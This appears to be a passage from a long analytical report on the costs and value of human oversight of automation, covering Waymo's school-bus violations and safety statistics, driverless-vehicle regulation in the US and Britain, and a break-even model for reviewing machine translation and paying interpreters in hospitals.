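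With two deaths, the fleet would need about 578 million miles to meet RAND's standard. That standard may be wrong for city streets, since it averages all American roads and counts people killed rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. In the areas IIHS studied, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. To meet a standard based on that rate, a fleet with two fatal crashes would need about 286 million miles. If nobody else dies, Waymo could meet the IIHS-based standard in 2026 but, at its current weekly mileage, would not meet RAND's until late 2027.

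Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. IIHS found no fatal crashes in 50 million miles of Waymo driving, but this is weak evidence, because average human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of driving that far without one. Showing a clear improvement would take more driving. RAND calculated that a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles before its death rate, if near the human average, could be estimated to within 20%.

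All these calculations assume that the fleet's risk stays the same as the miles accumulate. Waymo replaces its software repeatedly, so the total mileage comes from many versions. A new release can bring back a danger that the earlier miles seemed to rule out.

### A repeated failure inside a good average

By July 2025, Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles. In mid-September, most of the fleet received the software release that Waymo blames for its cars passing stopped school buses. The cars drove roughly 18 million miles over the next nine weeks, until Waymo finished installing the repair. At its usual rate, the fleet would have about 12 injury crashes over that distance, compared with 68 for human drivers. No car hit anyone while passing a stopped bus, so the violations did not affect the crash rate. If one had hit a child, the total would have risen from 12 to 13, and the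 fleet would still have looked far safer than human drivers.

The fault described in the recall may not explain every case. Atlanta's schools had recorded six violations since May, months before the release that Waymo blames, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025, it had one reported incident but judged that earlier ones were likely.

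Austin's school district counted 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars in the first months of the school year. In one, a pupil had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that the district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had stopped driving during those hours or planned to. Waymo refused, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, which adds that the company could instead have put safety drivers in the cars or used the online apps that track school buses to keep away from them.

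Waymo's safety chief told KSAT that the repair had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman roughly estimates that their record was perhaps ten times worse. Neither claim came with a count of how often the cars met a stopped bus, which is needed to settle the question. To show that a repaired car passes fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation. Its engineers could stage many of these on a closed track before the cars returned to school streets.

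The violations continued after the repair. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo passed a bus in Austin because a remote agent gave it a wrong answer, and two days later the district recorded another case, involving a bus on a special-needs route. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that cases like these led NHTSA to open its November query into the recall. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has had no citations since March 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. That is encouraging, but a citation depends on a camera or a witness. Koopman notes that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, while the Atlanta cases became known only because people happened to see them.

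A reader of Koopman's article asked whether it is worth accepting some rare failures from a car that prevents many injuries overall. Preventing those injuries is a strong reason not to ban the fleet, but it does little to justify refusing to keep the cars away from school buses while a known fault persists. Waymo could have kept most of the benefit and removed much of this danger by staying off a few streets at certain hours.

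### The Santa Monica collision

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account of how an empty Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and turned on to 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, moved forward and crossed quickly through the gap between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause.

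The car was well within the 25 mph speed limit at that point, but it had left a 15 mph zone about 40 feet, or a second and a half, earlier. Waymo says the car braked to under 6 mph before hitting her. Based on those figures, a car braking equally hard from 15 mph at the same spot would have stopped before reaching her. This estimate is rough, since a slower car would also have arrived a moment later.

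Waymo's claim that an attentive person would have hit the girl at 14 mph is about how quickly a driver reacts. It does not cover how fast a careful driver would have been going past a queue of parents dropping off children. NHTSA is investigating that question, including whether the car was appropriately cautious so close to a school, as well as what the car did after the impact.

### Who approves a driverless car in the US

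No federal agency tests how well a driverless car drives before it carries passengers. NHTSA told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it does not approve vehicles in advance. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the agency investigates if something seems wrong later. Those standards mainly cover equipment and crash protection, and none requires the software to stop for a school bus. Koopman would like standards for such behaviour, backed by a road test. He accepts that passing the test would not prove a car safe, but the test would keep clearly incapable cars off the road.

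Some federal standards are written for vehicles with drivers, so a vehicle built without a steering wheel or pedals may not meet them. Its maker can apply to NHTSA for an exemption. Zoox, owned by Amazon, obtained one in August 2025 that let it demonstrate such a vehicle on public roads. It needed a separate exemption to charge for rides.

Tesla instead certified that its Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, met every applicable standard. It began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine the data behind the certification and how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards did not apply. The inquiry covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, though Tesla started with only dozens, as the Associated Press reported in NOTUS's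 *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026). Because the inquiry concerns the paperwork and the equipment, finding no problems would not show that a Cybercab drives well.

States decide whether a company may operate on their roads. In California, a robotaxi company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles and, to carry paying passengers, from the Public Utilities Commission. These permits give the state some leverage after a failure. CBS News reported that in 2026 the department barred Waymo from freeways after incidents in construction zones. Texas long required much less, but in 2025 it passed a law that makes companies get state authorisation before running driverless vehicles commercially. Koopman proposes a points system like the one for human drivers, who would probably lose their licence for illegally passing dozens of school buses. Under this system, repeated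 violations would force a fleet to stop or to avoid certain places.

A company must report a crash to NHTSA if the automation was engaged within the 30 seconds before it. In June 2025 the agency raised the damage threshold, which should keep many trivial bumps out of the data. It still does not require companies to report their mileage. Companies also fill in the form differently. Waymo enters "none" for the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise, a former rival, entered a remote operator. Jang found that a search for "none" in the 2021–2024 reports returned 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage by month and place, separating driverless trips from supervised ones. This would take little effort, since companies already record their mileage, and would let outsiders check Tesla and Zoox as they now check Waymo.

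### Britain's approach

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires government authorisation before a vehicle can count as self-driving. The vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and the Act defines "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. A fleet that repeatedly broke traffic law could therefore fail the test even if it never crashed.

The safety benchmark is also higher than the average in Waymo's comparison. The government must set safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a standard that excludes drunk and distracted drivers. Nobody records how many miles careful people drive, so regulators can't look up their crash rate. They will need other evidence, such as comparisons of the software with an alert driver in simulated emergencies.

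Each authorised vehicle will have a named company that answers for how it drives, and operators will need a licence to run vehicles with nobody in charge on board. The government will be able to suspend or withdraw an authorisation after problems on the road. The main parts of the scheme are not yet in force, and ministers aim to bring them into force in the second half of 2027, so it is too early to know how strict the scheme will be in practice.

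### Metros and airliners

Metro trains have run without drivers since the 1980s, including in Lille from 1983. Tunnels, fences and, on many lines, platform doors keep people off the track, signalling keeps trains apart, and control room staff can stop a train and talk to its passengers. Because these lines have few unexpected hazards and stopping is usually safe, their engineers did not have to build software that interprets a busy street as well as a person can. Robotaxi companies can't fence off a city, but they can avoid some hazards by choosing where and when their cars drive.

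Automation flies airliners for most of a long journey, but they still carry at least two pilots. Aircraft makers have proposed letting one pilot handle the cruise alone while the other rests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned a study and concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The pilot flying might fall ill or doze off, and a colleague woken in an emergency would need time to become alert and understand the situation. Pilots also catch each other's mistakes, and the study found that existing cockpits had no adequate substitute for that. Although the automation has a long and very good record with two pilots watching it, the agency put the burden of proof on those who want to remove that check.

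## Comparing the cost of checking with the harm it prevents

An airline pays a second pilot on every flight, and a hospital pays a bilingual reviewer for every discharge sheet. Whether the money is well spent depends on how often the automation makes a harmful error, how many of those errors the checker catches, and how much harm each caught error would have done.

### The break-even rule

If H is the cost of one harmful error, and e and d are again the software's harmful error rate and the checker's detection rate, a check saves more than it costs when

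e × d × H > cost of the check

Suppose, using invented figures, that a hospital pays $40 to have a translated document reviewed, the software makes a harmful error in 2% of documents, and the reviewer catches 80% of those errors. Catching one error takes 62.5 reviews on average and costs $2,500, so review is worth paying for if a harmful error costs more than that. If better software makes harmful errors in only 0.2% of documents, and the reviewer catches only 40% of these rarer errors, catching one takes 1,250 reviews on average. Review is then worth paying for only if a harmful error costs more than $50,000.

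H is the average harm per error, including errors that hurt nobody, perhaps because a relative noticed the mistake. If one error in 100 leads to an injury costing $250,000 and the rest cost nothing, H is $2,500.

Reviewing a text that many patients will receive is much better value. If a hospital reviews a template once for $40 and gives it to 1,000 patients, the review costs 4 cents per patient. Even with the better software, the review is worth paying for if an error costs more than $50 for each patient who receives it.

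A second reviewer is harder to justify. In the first example, the first reviewer leaves errors in 0.4% of documents. A second reviewer who also charges $40 and catches half of those errors pays for itself only if an error costs more than $20,000. Reviewers who introduce errors also raise the threshold. If the reviewer checking the better software's output introduces an error into one correct document in 2,000, the threshold rises from $50,000 to about $133,000.

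### What the rule leaves out

The hospital pays for the review, but the patient bears most of the harm from an error. Suppose a wrong dose costs a family $9,000 in lost earnings and suffering and costs the hospital $1,000 in extra treatment. The full $10,000 is four times the threshold in the first example, but a hospital that counts only its own $1,000 would cancel the review. Similarly, a robotaxi company pays for oversight, while pedestrians bear most of the harm when its cars hit them. Fines and damages help by making the organisation that chose the check pay for some of the harm.

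Some losses can't sensibly be given a price. A driver who unknowingly agrees to a police search may lose no money, and an asylum seeker sent back to danger loses something that no court award could replace. Lawmakers often require a check in such cases. A US hospital can't skip the review of a machine-translated consent form, even if the review costs more than the harm it is expected to prevent. The hospital can still use the rule to choose between ways of doing the review, and to decide on checks that the law leaves optional.

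The rule also ignores delay, which can do more harm than the errors the check removes.

### What translation and interpreting cost

Public contracts give the most reliable prices because they bind the seller. The table uses three of them to price a 300-word discharge sheet. Linguistica International's *Remote Interpreting and Translating Services Master Agreement* (2025) and Hanna Interpreting Services' *Remote Interpreting and Translating Services Master Agreement* (2025) belong to the same family of US contracts. Language Link's *Translation Services* (2025) is a price sheet for urgent work in Washington State.

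| Service | Spanish | Somali |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistica International, standard translation | $30 | $51 |
| Hanna Interpreting Services, standard translation | $39 | $48 |
| Hanna Interpreting Services, if the buyer allows AI | $21 | $30 |
| Language Link, urgent translation | $87 | $87 |
| Language Link, proofreading an existing translation | $87 | $87 |

Raw machine output costs almost nothing by comparison. *Translation agency cost*, a blog post by the translation company Circle Translations, puts the price at $10 to $20 per million characters, or 2 to 4 cents for the sheet.

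Hanna's AI discount is 46% for Spanish and 31.5% for the least requested languages, and it does not apply to expedited work. It is unclear from the price sheet whether a person would still review the output. A US hospital should ask about this before accepting the discount, since most discharge sheets need a qualified translator's review. Post-editing by a person costs 25% to 57% less than human translation, according to another vendor, TheWordPoint (*Translation Service Prices 2026*, 2026).

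Checking a translation can cost as much as translating, or more. Language Link charges 29 cents a word for either. In 2021–22, the Canadian federal government's Translation Bureau charged 95 Canadian dollars an hour to revise a text in English or French and 71 to translate one. The Bureau explains in an article that revisers must catch every error without introducing new ones or rewriting the text.

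Paying by the hour may be cheaper for short texts. Hanna Interpreting Services' *BuyBoard Product Price List* (2026) lists proofreading at $100 an hour, before the discount for public buyers. A reviewer working at half the pace of the fastest editors in the QE4PE experiment would need 12 minutes for the sheet and cost $20. The $40 in the example is plausible, but a hospital could pay half or twice as much.

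Telephone interpreting may cost less than many people expect. Linguistica charges 47 cents a minute for Spanish and 53 cents for other spoken languages, so a 20-minute talk about discharge costs about $10. Video costs 77 cents a minute. Some other contracts charge more for telephone interpreting. A price list on GSA's US federal purchasing site has Spanish at 94 cents a minute, and Language Link charges 76 cents a minute in Iowa for medical calls outside standard hours.

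At these prices, an interpreter easily passes the break-even test. In the trial by Feinberg and colleagues, excluding the two languages with doubtful figures, Google Translate's voice mode made about 16 more clinically significant errors per 100 passages than interpreters did. If a 20-minute conversation contained only one such passage, a $10.60 interpreter's fee would be worth paying if an error cost more than about $66. This calculation treats the app as free and ignores any wait for the interpreter.

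### What patients get otherwise

*Prevalence of Professional Interpreter Use in Emergency Departments* (Li, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies from English-speaking emergency departments and found that staff used a professional interpreter in 29% of visits by patients who needed one. The share was 49% for children and 16% for adults. It was 33% in the US and 14% elsewhere, and it has not clearly risen since the 1990s. Results varied widely, with a low of 0.3% in one Canadian department, and 30 of the 32 studies covered a single site. The review excluded patients known to have declined an interpreter or seen a bilingual clinician, so the low use doesn't reflect patients' preferences.

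Communication can fail at discharge, even in children's hospitals. In one study described in *Understanding how language barriers in the paediatric emergency care setting influences safety*, 31% of discharge conversations took place without an interpreter. Families were more likely to receive complete instructions when a professional interpreted. Another study in the same review found gaps in parents' understanding whether or not they had an interpreter.

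Patients who don't share a language with their clinicians also return to hospital more often. *Association between language discordance and unplanned hospital readmissions or emergency department revisits* (Chu, Wong and colleagues, 2023) pooled 18 studies of adults and found 11% higher odds of readmission within about a month (95% confidence interval 4% to 18%). If 15% of other patients are readmitted, this adds about 14 readmissions per 1,000 patients. For children, the odds of returning to the emergency department within 72 hours were 12% higher.

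The gap disappeared where researchers had confirmed that patients had access to interpreters. These patients' odds of readmission were 10% lower than other patients', with an interval from 23% lower to 5% higher. This evidence is encouraging but fragile, because it comes from four groups of patients, apparently in only two studies, and hospitals that provide interpreters reliably may also do other things well. Nearly all the research was observational, and Chu and colleagues note that language is hard to separate from poverty, migration and racism.

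If, optimistically, interpreting closed the whole gap and a readmission costs $15,000, preventing 14 readmissions per 1,000 patients would save about $210 a patient. Two hours of telephone interpreting on Linguistica's contract costs at most $64, so interpreting would still pay for itself if it closed only a third of the gap. These results concern spoken help during care, so they don't measure what a better discharge sheet would save.

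The lack of help also changes the case for reviewing a translation. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients who read no English, 100 would misunderstand something that could harm them if they received only the English sheet. An unreviewed machine translation would reduce that number to 20, and a reviewed one would reduce it to 4. But if the review takes hours, some patients may leave with only the English sheet. If more than one in six did so, more patients would misunderstand something that could harm them than if everyone had received the unreviewed translation.

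A hospital can avoid that choice by having a telephone interpreter go through the instructions before the patient leaves and sending the reviewed sheet later. This costs about $10 more, and the family hears a correct version while they wait for the written one.

### How waiting changes willingness to use AI

Healthcare managers say they are much more willing to use machine interpreting when a human interpreter is slow to arrive. Boostlingo's *Three in Four Healthcare Leaders Would Turn to AI* (2026) reports that about one respondent in five would use AI immediately for a routine, lower-risk conversation, even with safeguards. About three in four would use it once the wait for an interpreter passed five minutes. The vendor's 123 respondents are not a representative sample, and the survey 
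asked what they would do rather than what they had done.

The jump is still large, even though the software becomes no more accurate during those five minutes. A hospital that connects interpreters within two minutes may therefore reduce risky uses of AI more than one that only bans the apps. The hospital should measure waits separately for each language and shift, because long waits for Somali at night would barely affect an average made up mostly of daytime Spanish calls.

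Cost was the most common language-access challenge in the survey, according to *8 Requirements for AI Medical Interpreting* (2026), a sponsored article in Fierce Healthcare. The article and Boostlingo's press release both report that 85% of respondents accepted AI for scheduling and billing, but the press release specifies a human interpreter as backup, while the article's wording is "with or without human backup". The difference affects a hospital's budget, because promising a backup means paying to keep interpreters available.

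### The same comparison for driving

Reliable public figures for the cost per mile of a safety driver or remote agent are hard to find, so this comparison uses an invented wage of $30 an hour. At that wage, a safety driver in a car averaging 15 mph adds $2 a mile. Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time, or about 11,800 hours of work a week. At the same wage, and with the fleet driving four million miles a week, the agents cost about 9 cents a mile. The real cost may be lower because half of them work in the Philippines, but this estimate excludes managers and the staff who collect stranded cars.

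Waymo's cars have about one injury crash every 1.5 million miles. Putting a safety driver in every car would cost about $3 million per injury crash prevented, even if the drivers prevented all of them. They would prevent fewer, because other people cause many of these crashes and safety drivers' attention fades on long, uneventful shifts. For a mature fleet with this record, a permanent safety driver looks like poor value. For new software, this calculation can't justify removing the driver, because the crash rate is still unknown.

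A cheaper check can easily be worth its cost. Suppose a second remote agent spends 30 seconds on each question about a stopped school bus, at a cost of 25 cents. If the first agent is wrong once in 1,000 answers and the second catches half of those mistakes, the check is worth its cost when a wrong answer causes more than $500 of harm on average. The average would reach $500 if one wrong answer in 10,000 led to $5 million of harm.

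Taking driverless cars off the road can also cause harm, because the people who drive instead also crash. On Waymo's own figures, average human drivers would have about 12 more injury crashes than its fleet over four million miles. A week's suspension could therefore cause up to 12 extra injury crashes if average drivers took over every trip. The number would be smaller in practice, since some passengers would walk, take a bus or stay at home. The estimate also depends on a disputed benchmark for human drivers.

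A narrow restriction would cause far less harm. If keeping the cars off certain streets at school times removed 1% of their mileage, it would lead to at most one extra injury crash every eight weeks under the same assumptions. A regulator can weigh that against the chance that a known fault will injure a child.

### Whether there are enough checkers

A hospital willing to pay for a reviewer may find that nobody is available. Canada's federal figures contain evidence both for and against a general shortage.

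Demand for traditional translation has fallen. The Translation Bureau's *Data and facts for fiscal year 2024–2025* lists 730 translators in March 2025, and its *Data and facts for fiscal year 2025–2026* lists 683 a year later. The Bureau's professionals translated about 253 million words in 2025–26, down from 371 million two years earlier. An election slowed the start of 2025–26, which explains some of the drop. GCtranslate, the Bureau's AI tool for civil servants, translated about 380 million words between its launch in June 2025 and the end of June 2026.

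The Translation Bureau plans to reduce its staff by 339, almost a quarter, over five years by not replacing people who leave, according to *Federal union concerned about planned cuts to Translation Bureau*, a Canadian Press report in Elliot Lake Today. The plan cites falling demand, which might seem to leave plenty of translators free to review machine output.

But translators don't necessarily have more time when orders drop. The Logic's *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator* reports that demand from federal departments fell 17% in 2023–24, while the Bureau's own translators had more work because it was sending less to freelancers. Many civil servants had switched to free online tools. CAPE, the translators' union, argues in *Canadian government undermines French language with reckless Translation Bureau cuts* (2025) that the cuts will force translators to work faster and will lower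 quality. The union has jobs to protect, but hurried reviewers probably would miss more errors.

By a rough calculation, there seem to be enough English and French translators for selective review. Checking one in ten of GCtranslate's words at 1,000 words an hour would take 38,000 hours, or about 56 hours for each of the Bureau's 683 translators. Checking everything would take each of them about 14 working weeks. Some of the 683 are managers or work in other languages, so the rest would each have more to do.

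Interpreters are scarcer. In November 2025, 10 of 60 candidates passed the Translation Bureau's accreditation exam, and 44 of 332 have passed since October 2021. The Bureau counted 39 students in interpreting programmes. In a statement that December, it acknowledged a shortage and described a two-year training programme for its new interpreters (Translation Bureau, 2025). These are mainly conference and parliamentary interpreters, so the exam results don't show how many people could interpret in a hospital.

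Hospitals have the most trouble finding interpreters for less common languages. Linguistica's contract sets the same price for Somali as for languages it doesn't list, but a set price doesn't guarantee that an interpreter will answer at 3 am. Pay may be part of the problem. In late 2024, a US language company offered 40 cents a minute for a Haitian Creole interpreter to work nights, while a hospital in Palo Alto offered at least $81,806 a year for a Spanish interpreter on day shifts. Even with 40 paid hours every week, the Haitian Creole interpreter would earn about $50,000 a year.

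Low contract prices limit what agencies can pay interpreters. At 53 cents a minute, an agency receives about $32 for an hour of interpreting, which also has to cover its own costs. Linguistica charges the same for general, medical and legal work, so it has little reason to pay more for a medical specialist. A hospital that wants specialists should require the qualification in its contract and check that the interpreters have it.

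### Keeping reviewers' skills

Post-editing lets a few translators cover more text. Briva-Iglesias cites work by Brewster and colleagues in which post-edited translations were at least as good as professional ones and took much less time. That makes each reviewer more valuable, but it may change how future reviewers learn.

Direct evidence that post-editors lose their translation skills is hard to find. The concern comes mostly from Bainbridge's account of factory operators. Post-editors stay closer to the original work than operators who watch dials, because they still read both languages and correct sentences. Beginners may be at greater risk if software translates the simple leaflets they used to practise on.

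Hospitals can guard against this fairly cheaply by having reviewers translate one sheet in ten from scratch. A review costs $20 and a Spanish translation costs $39, so this adds an average of $1.90 a sheet. A second reviewer could compare some of these translations with the machine's versions to see whether the reviewers' own work was still safer.
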